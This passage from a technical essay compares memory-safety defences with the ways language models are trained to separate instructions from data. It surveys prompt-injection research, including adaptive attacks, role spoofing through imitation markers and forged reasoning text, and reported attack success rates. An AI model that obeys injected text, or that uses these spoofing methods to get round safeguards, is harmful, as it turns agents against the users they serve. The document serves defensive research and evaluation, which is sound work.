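| Data-flow integrity | 104% | 155% | No |
| Full memory-safety checks | 116% | 300% | No |

Before the program reads a value, data-flow integrity verifies that a legitimate instruction was the last to write it. It would have caught the attack on the example server, because step 2 had changed a variable that only step 1 should set. Full memory-safety checks track which memory each pointer may access and whether that memory is still in use. They would have blocked the overflow itself.

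The figures come from different machines and tests, so small differences mean little. But Szekeres and colleagues observed that defences with a slowdown above roughly 10% rarely came into wide use, and the two defences that protected data most thoroughly slowed programs by about ten times that much. Compatibility mattered too. The shadow stack was fast enough but could interfere with how programs handle errors.

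Memory tagging makes some of this protection practical by moving the checks into hardware. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* (2025) describes a version built into the iPhone 17. The system gives each block of memory a secret tag, and any request to use the block must carry the same tag. Neighbouring blocks get different tags, so the hardware stops an overflow when it crosses from one to the next. When the system reuses a block, it changes the tag, so a leftover pointer to the old contents no longer works. The hardware checks the tag before the attacker has changed anything, so it protects ordinary variables as well as return addresses.

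Tagging combines a rule, that a request's tag must match the memory's tag, with a secret, the tag itself. The hardware always enforces the rule, but an attacker who learns a tag can make a request that passes. Researchers have done this on Google's Pixel phones through side effects of speculative execution, in which a processor guesses which instructions will come next and runs them early. Apple says it designed its chips so that tags cannot influence speculative execution, and that it regularly changes the starting value of the random generator that picks the tags.

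Even when tags stay secret, tagging does not catch an overflow from one part of a block to another, because the whole block has the same tag. If the example server kept its buffer and *level* in one block, tagging would not stop the guest. Apple acknowledges that such flaws remain but calls them extremely rare.

Apple set aside chip area, processor speed and memory for the system. The system limits this overhead by tagging only smaller blocks and protecting larger ones in software, and Apple reports a minimal effect on performance. Apple's own attack team worked on the design for five years and tried to rebuild earlier real-world exploits against it, but could not get any of them working again, even by substituting new flaws. This is stronger evidence than a count of blocked exploits because the team adapted its attacks to the defence. However, Apple was testing its own product.

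In May 2026 Calif, a security company, announced the first public exploit to corrupt the memory of the macOS kernel, the core of the operating system, on an M5 Mac with this protection switched on. *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit* (2026) quotes Calif describing it as a data-only attack that used two flaws to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview helped find the flaws and develop the exploit. The attacker needed an account on the computer, whereas Apple was most concerned about remote attacks on phones. The exploit fits the prediction of Chen and colleagues that better protection of control flow would push attackers towards data.

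### Removing the flaw

Memory-safe languages prevent most of these flaws. In Rust, for example, the compiler rejects ordinary code in which a pointer could outlive the data it refers to. The running program also checks positions in a list and stops if one is out of range. In the example server, the overlong request would cause an error and leave *level* unchanged.

Szekeres and colleagues thought rewriting the billions of lines of existing C and C++ was unrealistic. Google instead concentrated on new code in its Android operating system. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 for the first time, compared with an industry norm of 70%. By then Google's Android developers were adding slightly more Rust than C++, after allowing for deletions.

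A falling share could partly reflect a rise in other kinds of flaw, so the number of flaws per line is more informative. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical rate for Android's C and C++ code was close to 1,000 per million. The comparison favours Rust somewhat, since people have had much longer to find flaws in the older code, and a rate based on a single case is very uncertain. Even if Google had missed another 49 flaws, though, Rust's rate would still be a hundred times lower.

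About 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things that the compiler cannot check. If those blocks were as error-prone as C, they alone would have contained about 200 vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep suggests that they have fewer partly because reviewers give them extra attention and partly because many of Rust's checks still apply inside them.

Rust also saved work. Google's developers spent about 25% less time reviewing changes in Rust than changes in C++, and undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. The defences that programmers added to C and C++ had nearly always made software slower or harder to maintain. But Rust does not prevent logic errors, such as a permission check that tests the wrong condition, and more than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 were unrelated to memory safety.

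The one flaw in Android's Rust code was a buffer overflow in an image library, which Google fixed before release. Attackers could not have exploited it on devices with Android's standard memory allocator, which surrounds large blocks with pages that a program cannot access. Vander Stoep argues that removing flaws makes such defences more effective, because attackers often need to combine several flaws to get past them.

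## How models are trained to separate instructions from data

Learned separation is a boundary between instructions and data that exists only in a model's trained behaviour. The forecast's second premise is that this boundary could stop instruction injection completely. How close developers have come to this depends on the method and on how they count failures.

### Measuring separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a measure that doesn't involve an attacker. They give a model a task and some data, along with a short unrelated instruction called a probe. For example, the task might be to summarise a paragraph about farming, and the probe might ask for the capital of France. They run the model twice, first with the probe among the instructions and then with it inside the paragraph. A model that perfectly separates instructions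 from data answers the question in the first run and treats it as one more sentence to summarise in the second.

Each probe comes with a witness, a word that will almost certainly appear if the model has carried out the probe and is unlikely to appear otherwise. Here it would be "Paris". The score is then a simple ratio:

separation = (cases with the witness in the first run but not the second) ÷ (all cases with the witness in the first run)

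A second score, utility, measures how often the witness appeared in the first run. Without it, a model that ignored most instructions could appear to separate instructions from data very well.

None of the models tested separated instructions from data well. Rewording the prompt and fine-tuning the model (training it further on examples) either helped little or made the model less useful. The probes were harmless and nobody had tuned them to get through, so the score measures how a model ordinarily behaves. Measuring how well it resists a deliberate attack requires a different test.

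### The instruction hierarchy

OpenAI trains its models to follow the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace, Xiao and others introduced in 2024, according to *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026). In the original training, the model learned to follow all its instructions when the lower-ranked ones agreed with the higher ones, and to respond as if a lower-ranked instruction were not there when it conflicted with them. OpenAI has since added a developer role between system and user, for the companies that build products on its models.

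Guo and colleagues state the ranking as a rule about sets. B₀ is the set of all possible responses, and Cᵢ is the set of responses that the i-th role would accept, counting down from the top:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose the system message requires output in JSON, a structured data format, and the user asks for an answer in French. The model should follow both by writing JSON with French text in it. If a web page then contains an instruction to write plain prose, the model can't follow all three, so it should ignore that instruction.

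This rule ranks instructions, which is not quite the same as separating instructions from data. If a web page contained an instruction to send a copy of the agent's answer to a stranger, that instruction would not contradict either of the other two messages. Read literally, the rule would let the agent comply unless a higher-ranked message forbade it. Zverev and colleagues' measure is stricter because it gives text in the data no authority, even when nothing conflicts with it. OpenAI's tests for agents are also stricter than the rule, since an agent fails if it takes on a task outside the user's request.

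The runtime labels each message as coming from the user or from a tool, and only these labels are fixed by construction. The model has to learn to recognise the label, detect conflicts between instructions and follow the higher-ranked one, and it can fail at any of these steps. Ye and colleagues' "role confusion" is a failure to recognise the label.

### Reinforcement learning against an attacker

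Training a model to follow the hierarchy is hard for three reasons. If a model breaks a system rule while solving a difficult problem, the cause may be poor problem-solving rather than giving the rule too little priority. If another model does the grading, the model in training may learn to produce answers that the grader wrongly marks as correct. And a model can often score well by refusing everything that looks suspicious. Guo and colleagues designed IH-Challenge, a set of training tasks, to avoid these problems.

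The tasks are deliberately easy. Some impose one rule, such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN secret, and others combine between two and six. A third group asks the model to pick something out of a message, such as the last city it names, and print it in a fixed format. The fourth consists of harmless requests that an attacker has reworded to look forbidden, and here a refusal counts as a failure. A round of training goes as follows:

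1. A prepared task supplies the higher-ranked instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranked message, and a short Python program that can tell whether a response obeys the higher-ranked instruction.
2. A second model, with no safety training, writes a message for the slot. It tries each draft on the current version of the model in training, sees the grade, and revises until it gives up or runs out of tries.
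3. The model in training responds several times to the final message.
4. The program grades each response, and reinforcement learning makes the responses that passed more likely in future.

The attacking model never changes, but its messages get harder to resist because it tests them on a defender that keeps improving. Guo and colleagues also mixed ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, into the training so that the defender would not lose other skills.

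They applied this to GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. In the table, a higher score is always better.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 robustness tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Conflicts between system and user | 84% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test | 88% | 91% |
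| Harmless requests, IH-Challenge | 79% | 100% |
| Harmless requests, TensorTrust | 91% | 90% |
| Chat answers compared with those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

The improvement carried over to attacks that Guo and colleagues had kept out of training, including messages containing a fake system message, and to tasks that a short program could not grade. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The perfect score on the internal injection test is less impressive than it looks, because that test uses a fixed list of attacks and the gain on the public test was only three points.

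When Guo and colleagues left the harmless requests out of the training, average robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7%. But the score for handling harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on a separate safety test fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. Measuring robustness alone can therefore favor models that refuse too much.

In a tougher test, Guo and colleagues recruited 127 remote workers across the United States and let them use the model's responses to refine their attacks. The bounty for each combination of model and task type was usually $510, shared among those who succeeded. The workers succeeded in 36.2% of their assigned tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, though they averaged 52 attempts per task against the trained model and 33 against the original. Adding a second copy of the trained model to check the first one's responses lowered the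 success rate to 7.1%.

Only 0.4% of individual attempts against the trained model succeeded, but the attackers succeeded in more than one task in nine. The same experiment can therefore give very different impressions of the model's resistance, depending on whether results are reported by attempt or by task.

Guo and colleagues also froze the trained model and used reinforcement learning to improve an attacker against it. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate rose as training went on. The rate rose more slowly when a second model checked the responses.

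### Preference training against injected instructions

A second line of work changes the format of the prompt. In *StruQ* (2024), Chen, Piet and colleagues proposed splitting every query into an instruction part and a data part, separated by reserved markers. A filter removes those markers from the data before the model sees it, so an attacker cannot end the data part early and start a new instruction part. The researchers then trained a model on examples in which the data sometimes contained a stray instruction and the target output was the answer to the genuine one. This worked well against simple injections, but attacks optimised by computer against the model still succeeded fairly often.

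SecAlign, from an overlapping group, changed the training. The earlier method only showed the model what a good response looks like. SecAlign shows it a pair of responses to the same prompt, where the good one answers the genuine instruction and the bad one obeys the instruction hidden in the data. Training then widens the gap between them, using a standard method called direct preference optimisation:

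loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(good) ÷ π₀(good)) − log(π(bad) ÷ π₀(bad)) ] )

π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this training began. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the training penalises changes from the original model. The loss falls when the good response becomes more likely than it was at the start, and also when the bad one becomes less likely. The model now learns to avoid obeying the injection, whereas before, the examples only left that response out.

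In *Meta SecAlign* (2025), Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues applied the method to Meta's openly available Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion parameters. They added a role for untrusted data to the model's usual system and user roles. They built the training pairs from ordinary question-and-answer material and put the injected instruction sometimes before the genuine data and sometimes after it, so that the model would not just learn to ignore the end of a text. The model's resistance to injected instructions also extended to agents that call tools or browse the web, which the training had not covered.

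The filter and the placement of text in the data role are fixed by construction, and an attacker cannot forge a marker because ordinary software strips it out. But an instruction in plain English needs no marker and passes through the filter unchanged, so only training makes the model prefer the good response. The training pairs also all concern injected instructions, so they give the model no practice with an email that is misleading but contains no instructions.

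### Separate representations for instructions and data

Both methods give a token the same embedding regardless of who wrote it. Guo and colleagues credit Wu and others (2024) with one remedy, which is to learn an extra vector for each role and add it to the embedding of every token from that role.

*ASIDE* (2025), by Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, makes the difference larger and fixes it in advance. It leaves the embeddings of instruction tokens unchanged and rotates those of data tokens by 90 degrees. The rotation turns each successive pair of numbers (a, b) in an embedding into (−b, a) and adds no parameters to train. The rotated vector has the same length as the original, and it is at right angles to it because a·(−b) + b·a = 0 for every pair. The word "delete" therefore enters the model as one vector in a developer's instruction and as a different vector in an email.

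The model has to adapt to the rotated embeddings, so the researchers fine-tuned it on ordinary examples of instructions with data, none of which contained attacks. Separation still improved on the measure that Zverev and colleagues had proposed, without a loss of utility, and the model became more resistant to prompt injection. This suggests that part of the original problem was that models did not reliably track where text came from.

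Of the three approaches, ASIDE guarantees the most by design. Even a perfect imitation of a system message in a web page gets rotated embeddings, provided that the surrounding software has correctly marked the page as data. But the rotation only records the source of a token, like an NX bit that no processor checks. Attention still mixes the rotated vectors with all the others, and nothing except training stops them from influencing what the model does next. ASIDE is built into the architecture, as Pant and colleagues wanted, but it enforces only a difference in representation.

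### What the scores of deployed models count

Companies that sell access to models publish safety results in system cards. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones in results from October 2026. The smaller GPT-6 Luna resisted 95.80% of the indirect attacks.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines the two tests. In the direct test, a user tries to get the model to break a rule in a higher-ranked message, on tasks much like those of IH-Challenge. In the indirect test, the attack arrives through a third party's tool and is meant to make an agent do something outside the user's request. The attacker in both is GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained against defending models to find prompt injections, and it controls a single message. OpenAI divides successful attacks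 by the number of times GPT-Red queried the defender, so both percentages are rates per attempt. They correspond to the per-attempt figure of 99.6% in the experiment with paid attackers, not to the 88.3% of tasks in which those attackers failed.

GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks, so about one in 35 succeeded. This was only slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which resisted 96.23%. The larger GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79%, so about one in 480 succeeded, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra also scored 99.99% on the direct test, but there was little left to improve there. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) puts GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate on that test at about 0.05%. OpenAI published a newer card, for GPT-6.2, on November 17, so these scores are for its autumn models, not its latest.

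Models have improved quickly even on OpenAI's older tests, which used known attacks. On the test for search and function calls, GPT-5.1 scored 42.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.0%. OpenAI dropped that test for GPT-6 because recent models had come too close to a perfect score.

However, the high scores against GPT-Red are somewhat weaker evidence of general resistance, because OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and extended the same approach for Astra. Two other tests of Astra and related models give some idea of how far the resistance extends beyond GPT-Red's attacks.

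In the first, an agent doing a browsing task could find a simulated message board full of instructions to do improper things, such as disclose private information. OpenAI had revised the test repeatedly to draw out bad behaviour. In runs where the agent found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the improper action 52% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 11% of the time and Astra never. The ranking matches the one from GPT-Red, but GPT-6 Sol's failure rate is about four times its rate there.

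In the second test, Gray Swan, an outside company that tests the security of AI systems, ran 1,810 attacks on Astra that it had selected from public contests held in early 2026. The attacks covered coding, tool use and control of a computer. Astra's estimated attack success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the different harmful actions, so they are not directly comparable with Astra's 99.79% against GPT-Red. Fifteen attempts can raise the chance of success at most fifteenfold, so Astra failed in at least 0.57% of single attempts, more than twice its failure rate against GPT-Red.

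Comparisons between companies need the same care. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the German IT firm ctsd, gives 4.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 8.5% for Astra, and describes Astra's figure as the share of tested scenarios in which it fails. These figures can be used to rank the models only if both models were tested on the same attacks, with the same number of attempts allowed.

OpenAI's most demanding published test concerns dots, agents built on Astra that run continuously and read a user's email as it arrives. In one version, each of 100 agents received 500 simulated emails, of which 166 were attacks by GPT-Red. In another, GPT-Red kept refining a single email in response to what the agent did, making 2,638 attempts in total. No attack succeeded in either version. Human testers also found dots resistant to hidden instructions, but their early attempts exposed weaknesses in how the agents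 handled sensitive information and when they asked for permission. OpenAI then rewrote the policy that tells an agent when to seek the user's approval. It acknowledged that some known vulnerabilities remained, but judged them hard enough to exploit that it could release the product. Because the policy is text that the model has learned to follow, this fix also relies on learned separation.

An attacker who gets one try against Astra may already be finding injection harder than reuse. But an attacker with 15 tries and a collection of existing attacks could still expect to succeed with about one in twelve harmful actions. Those attacks date from months before Astra's release, so nobody had tuned them to it. DEP did not fail at a comparable rate against code injection alone.

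## Whether models hold the boundary they are trained on

Gray Swan's attacks on Astra were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can see how the model responds and change the attack. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the specific defence being tested. Results against adaptive attacks are the best evidence of whether the boundary holds, and therefore of whether attackers need reuse at all.

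### Attacks tuned to the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Their automated attacks all repeatedly proposed texts, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the scores to improve the next texts. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. The attack success rate rose above 90% against most of the defences.

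The 12 defenses included StruQ and Meta SecAlign, which both train a model to ignore instructions in data. The attack on StruQ worked in every case the researchers tried. Most of the attacking texts imitated a system message in ordinary words, which StruQ's filter lets through. Attacks on Meta SecAlign had succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a public test in which agents handle simulated email, banking, travel and team chat. When Nasr and colleagues tuned their attack to Meta SecAlign, it succeeded 96% of the time.

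The researchers used a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break these defences, not how much effort it would take. Their results therefore don't settle whether injection takes less effort than reuse. They do suggest that the training failed because the defences had learned from attacks that were fixed in advance or fairly weak. Research on image recognition had already found that such training does not generalise, and that only training that keeps generating new attacks against the current model produces meaningful resistance.

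OpenAI trains its models this way, using attacks from an attacker model called GPT-Red. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe the attacker's training as the largest documented training run for language-model safety. GPT-Red found working attacks on every model in the GPT-5 series before GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues still say robustness "remains far from solved".

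Commercial models had become hard for outsiders to attack by then. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) report that their better automated method succeeded about 5% of the time against GPT-5, compared with 45.2% against a small open model. Attacks they tuned on small open models did not work on GPT-5. Two other automated methods failed completely against GPT-5.6.

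That complete failure turned out to say more about the attackers than about GPT-5.6. These methods train an attacking model by rewarding its successes, so an attacker that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, trained one against a series of increasingly resistant models, so that it had some success at every stage. They then measured how often it succeeded on a test with 560 injection cases:

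| Target | Single attempts | At least one of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |

The attacker was a small open model with four billion parameters that had never trained against GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in only 4.2% of its indirect attacks on the same model, but the tasks were different, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Yin and colleagues' attacker had also practised on one of the three kinds of task in the test. Within ten attempts, it succeeded against GPT-6 Luna in 80.0% of cases of that kind, and in 47.0% and 15.0% of cases of the other two. Even the lowest of these rates is well above the older methods' 0% success rate against GPT-5.6.

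The strongest models do better. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (November 2026) reported on tests at Google DeepMind, where fixed attacks and even human testers had nearly stopped succeeding against the newest Gemini models. They built 100 scenarios in which the attacker wants the agent to make a harmless but irrelevant tool call, such as recording a blood-pressure reading when the user has asked for a tutoring session. A model may refuse a dangerous injected command because it looks dangerous, whoever it came from, so harmless commands test more directly whether the model respects the boundary.

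The attackers were 16 cooperating agents with up to 320 queries per scenario. With Gemini 4 Argon as the model behind the attackers, the defending models resisted in the following shares of scenarios:

| Defender | First 150 queries | All 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

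Argon's resistance depended heavily on which model was attacking it. None of the weaker attacking models succeeded in more than about 3% of scenarios within 150 queries. Even when Argon was the attacker, it took more than 700 queries per success, assuming the attacking agents used all their queries in the 66 scenarios where they failed. That would stop an attacker who has a single chance to send an email. It is less of an obstacle to someone who can rehearse on their own copy of the agent, where failed attempts have few consequences, although they would need to know roughly what the victim's agent will be doing. Google switched off the filters that normally surround its models, so these figures measure only the resistance that comes from the model's training.

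### How a model tells who is speaking

A model could resist an injected command either because it detects that the text came from a tool or because the text resembles attacks in its training data. Ye and colleagues point out that only the first kind of resistance would carry over to an attack unlike any in training. They developed a role probe to find out which kind models have.

To build a probe, the researchers took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in the tags for every role in turn. They ran the tagged passages through a model and recorded its internal state, a long list of numbers, at every token. They then trained a simple linear classifier to tell from this state which tag had enclosed the token. Because every passage appeared under every tag, the classifier could not rely on topic or style and could learn only how the tag affects the internal state. For any new token,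 it gives a probability for each role.

Ye and colleagues first applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening. It included some of the model's private reasoning, and they measured how strongly the model's internal state marked that part as reasoning:

| Tags on the conversation | Average probability of "reasoning" |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags around everything | 85% |

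Removing the tags or replacing them with false ones made almost no difference. When false tags marked the whole text as the user's, the probability of "user" was only 2%. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern with 200 real conversations and four open models. When they put users' messages inside tool tags, the probability of "user" stayed between 76% and 88%, and the probability of "tool" never exceeded 20%. A model can therefore mistake a web page written in a user's style for a user's message, despite the page's label.

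They next tested whether this affects what models do by having an agent with access to a private file summarise a web page that contained a command to send the file to a stranger. Most models obeyed the command 0% to 2% of the time, and one obeyed it 26% of the time. When the page also contained text in the style of the model's own reasoning, the rate rose to between 56% and 70%.

The forged reasoning worked because of its style, not its arguments. In a related test with harmful chat requests, absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. When Ye and colleagues then had another model rewrite the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the characteristic phrasing, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

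A final experiment tested more ordinary injections. The researchers framed one command in 212 ways and made 1,000 attempts on an agent. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time where the probe gave the command the lowest probability of being user text, and 70% of the time where it gave the highest. The probe measures this probability before the model writes anything, so the confusion cannot be a by-product of obeying. A framing that sounds more like a user might also be more persuasive for other reasons, but the link held after the researchers controlled for the claimed source.

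Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist injection by memorizing attacks rather than by tracking roles. This is consistent with the success of adaptive attacks, but their probes cover only four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so they cannot show whether the more resistant models of late 2026 share this weakness or have partly overcome it.

### Replies and replications

GPT-Red provides some independent support. Wallace and colleagues found that it, too, had produced a search result that imitated the defending model's reasoning. The defending model then referred to the forged text as its own earlier thinking.

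*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that models lose track of who is speaking, but found that style is only part of the reason. Models also rely on the markers that open and close each message. Ordinary software reserves special tokens for these markers and keeps them out of web pages and emails. An attacker can still type characters that resemble a marker, and models often treat the imitation as real.

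Models differ in how much they rely on each cue. When the researchers asked models whether a snippet had come from a tool, imitation markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading content. On simple simulated tasks, an attack that combined both cues succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%.

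On AgentDojo, Edelman and colleagues also measured how often models carried out the same malicious tasks when the real user asked for them. Claude Opus 5 complied with 28.6% of the user's requests and 29.7% of the injected ones. GPT-5.4 complied with 49.8% and 47.8%. Both models refused the user about as often as the attacker, so their refusals depended on what the request was, and its source made almost no difference. A reader who saw only an attack success rate of 30% could wrongly attribute all the refusals to the boundary between instructions and data.

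These tests let the attacker insert characters that many tools would alter before passing text to a model. Under AgentDojo's usual formatting, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4 but not on Opus 5. With another common format, both models obeyed injected requests more than 80% as often as they obeyed the user's.

Training a model to resist one kind of deception did little to help it resist the other. Edelman and colleagues started with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that both kinds fooled completely. After training on misleading content, the model handled new examples of misleading content well, but its accuracy against imitation markers reached 36.2% at best. Training on imitation markers gave it no protection against misleading content. The researchers accept that future models may learn to resist the attacks in their paper, but they doubt that more examples will teach a model the correct rule.

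In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave small open models the same sentence either as a request to carry out or as a note to summarise. A classifier could tell the two apart from the model's internal state, even when the researchers reversed the formatting cues it had learned from. It scored about 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the distinction exists inside the model. But altering the corresponding part of the state in the early and middle layers of one model never changed its choice of tool. The same alteration in later layers changed between 82% and 98% of choices.

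This does not contradict Ye and colleagues, who tested whether the model registers a tag that conflicts with the style of the text. In Yu and colleagues' test, the wording of the user's request showed whether the sentence was an instruction. Yu and colleagues show that a model can contain information about a text's role without that information controlling what the model does next, so better tracking of roles might not be enough.

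The other study, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), rebuilt the role probes on newer Qwen and Gemma models to see whether they could detect injections. The probes scored between 0.63 and 0.82 on the same scale, which is better than guessing but too weak to rely on. These probes measured how much a text resembled a system message rather than a user message. Edelman and colleagues trained their probes on whole conversations of random tokens and separated attacks from clean text almost perfectly. How well a probe detects confusion evidently depends a good deal on its training.

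### The inseparability theorem

All of this evidence concerns particular models, and a better-trained one might do better. Pant and colleagues offer a proof that no amount of training can be enough. Their theorem concerns what they call semantic-faithful control, which a model has if its decisions about refusing, using tools, choosing a policy and writing to memory depend only on what untrusted text means, not on how it is encoded. An email in plain text and the same email in a simple code must lead to exactly the same probabilities for every such decision.

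The theorem states that no mechanism inside a standard model can guarantee this property, given three premises.

First, untrusted text enters the computation that produces the model's decisions, because attention gives that text some weight at the points where they are made. This is true of any useful model, since an agent that took in nothing from an email could not summarise it.

The second premise is that the model cannot identify the source of text perfectly from its internal states. Suppose that trusted and untrusted text are equally common, and that something has to guess from a single internal state which of the two produced it. The lowest possible error rate is

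P = ½(1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. If p(z) is the probability that trusted text produces the state z, and q(z) is the probability that untrusted text does, then

TV = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|

with the sum running over all possible states. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same state.

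Suppose there are only two states, A and B. Trusted text produces A 95% of the time and B 5% of the time, and untrusted text does the reverse. The two probabilities differ by 0.9 for each state, so TV = ½(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.9. The formula gives P = ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.05, an error rate of 5%. This matches the best strategy, which is to guess "trusted" for A and "untrusted" for B and is wrong 5% of the time. The error disappears only if TV is 1. An attacker could succeed more than 5% of the time by choosing text that produces A.

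The third premise is that correct behaviour on training examples does not guarantee correct behaviour on other inputs. People can express one meaning in endless ways, through paraphrase, translation, odd spelling or strings of meaningless characters, and training covers only a finite number of them.

Pant and colleagues argue from these premises that any defence inside the model has to rely on what it has learned, because untrusted text reaches the decisions and the model cannot perfectly filter it by source. Since training cannot cover every encoding, they conclude that there must be some encoding for which the model's behaviour has no guarantee.

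The theorem does not apply to designs that enforce the separation. Pant and colleagues exempt three:

- models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate components, which interact only through restricted channels
- models whose attention cannot carry information from untrusted positions into the computation that makes decisions
- systems in which separate software, outside the model's control, decides whether to allow a tool call or a write to memory

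They also count ASIDE as an example of the separation they want, although it enforces only a difference in representation.

### What the proof establishes

The second premise is the weakest. Pant and colleagues prove that the states overlap, but only for single tokens before any processing, where "the" has the same embedding whoever wrote it. They assume that later states overlap too. A model's decisions depend on these later states, which also reflect the surrounding text and tags.

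The paper supports the assumption with measurements from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The maximum mean discrepancy between the model's states for system prompts and for user messages rose from 0.61 at the first layer measured to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at the last. The paper takes this to mean that the two groups of states always overlap. But maximum mean discrepancy, unlike total variation distance, does not directly measure overlap. Two groups can lie close together, and so score low, without sharing any states.

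A proof by Edelman and colleagues bears on this theorem, although they were not writing about it. They constructed a small two-layer model that gives each token the same embedding regardless of who wrote it. In any conversation up to a fixed length, the model correctly identifies whether the last message before its reply came from the user or a tool, whatever an attacker has written there. It does this by finding the latest genuine marker and reading the role word that follows. The construction depends on software keeping the reserved tokens out of untrusted text. Pant and colleagues regard markers as forgeable, which is true only where software fails to keep them out. A shared embedding therefore does not in itself prevent a model from tracking roles perfectly, although training has evidently not led large models to do so. A model that knows the role may still not act on it.

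The step from the third premise to the conclusion has a different problem. The last lines of the proof go from the claim that a defence cannot guarantee the property to the claim that the property fails for some pair of texts, which does not follow. Sorting a thousand lists correctly does not prove that a program will sort the next one, but the program may still sort every list correctly. Likewise, finite training does not certify a model's behaviour on new encodings, but that is not evidence that the behaviour is wrong. A guarantee could also come from something other than the training examples. Edelman and colleagues obtained theirs by analysing the model's weights, though nobody knows how to do that for a large model.

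Semantic-faithful control is also an odd measure of prompt injection, and the theorem could be correct yet reveal little about how often attacks succeed. A model that obeyed every injected instruction, however it was phrased, would satisfy the definition, while one that almost never obeyed them would violate it if a change of spelling moved the probability of refusal from 99.98% to 99.99%.

Pant and colleagues tried five well-known attack techniques on two small open models, and both models refused all five. The attacks did change the length and wording of the replies, which shows that untrusted text influences the output. They acknowledge that these changes don't directly violate the property they define, since the models still refused. Five familiar attacks are also far too few to show that the models were safe. Their evidence of actual failures comes from other researchers, who found,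 for example, meaningless strings that make models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse.

Good behaviour in training and testing cannot prove that a model will never obey untrusted text, whereas non-executable memory guarantees that the processor will not run code from the pages it marks.

### The second premise

The forecast's second premise, that learned separation at best prevents instruction injection, is correct about the best case. But no developer has shown that its training achieves this, and injection still works against most models. An attacker who can get a DeepSeek model to follow injected commands in 99 of 100 scenarios does not need reuse attacks, which chain legitimate tools and instructions. Against Gemini 4 Argon, injection took hundreds of queries and an equally capable attacking model, and it still failed in two-thirds of scenarios. Only models that resistant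 give attackers a reason to switch to reuse, as non-executable memory once did, and even then only if reuse takes less effort than injection.

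## Attacks that chain legitimate tools and instructions

Several research groups have built attacks on language models that they compare to return-oriented programming, and others have made agents do harm with tools that are individually harmless. These attacks might support the forecast's third premise, that combinations of an agent's trusted instructions, tools and data can do harm. But many of them work only because the model obeys the attacker, which is the failure that learned separation is supposed to prevent. Such attacks are still a form of injection, even when they use legitimate tools.

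### Four tests

An attack on an agent is a true counterpart of code reuse if it passes four tests:

1. The agent does not obey any untrusted text as an instruction.
2. Every tool, skill and instruction that the attack uses is legitimate.
3. The attacker influences the order in which the agent uses them, or the inputs they receive.
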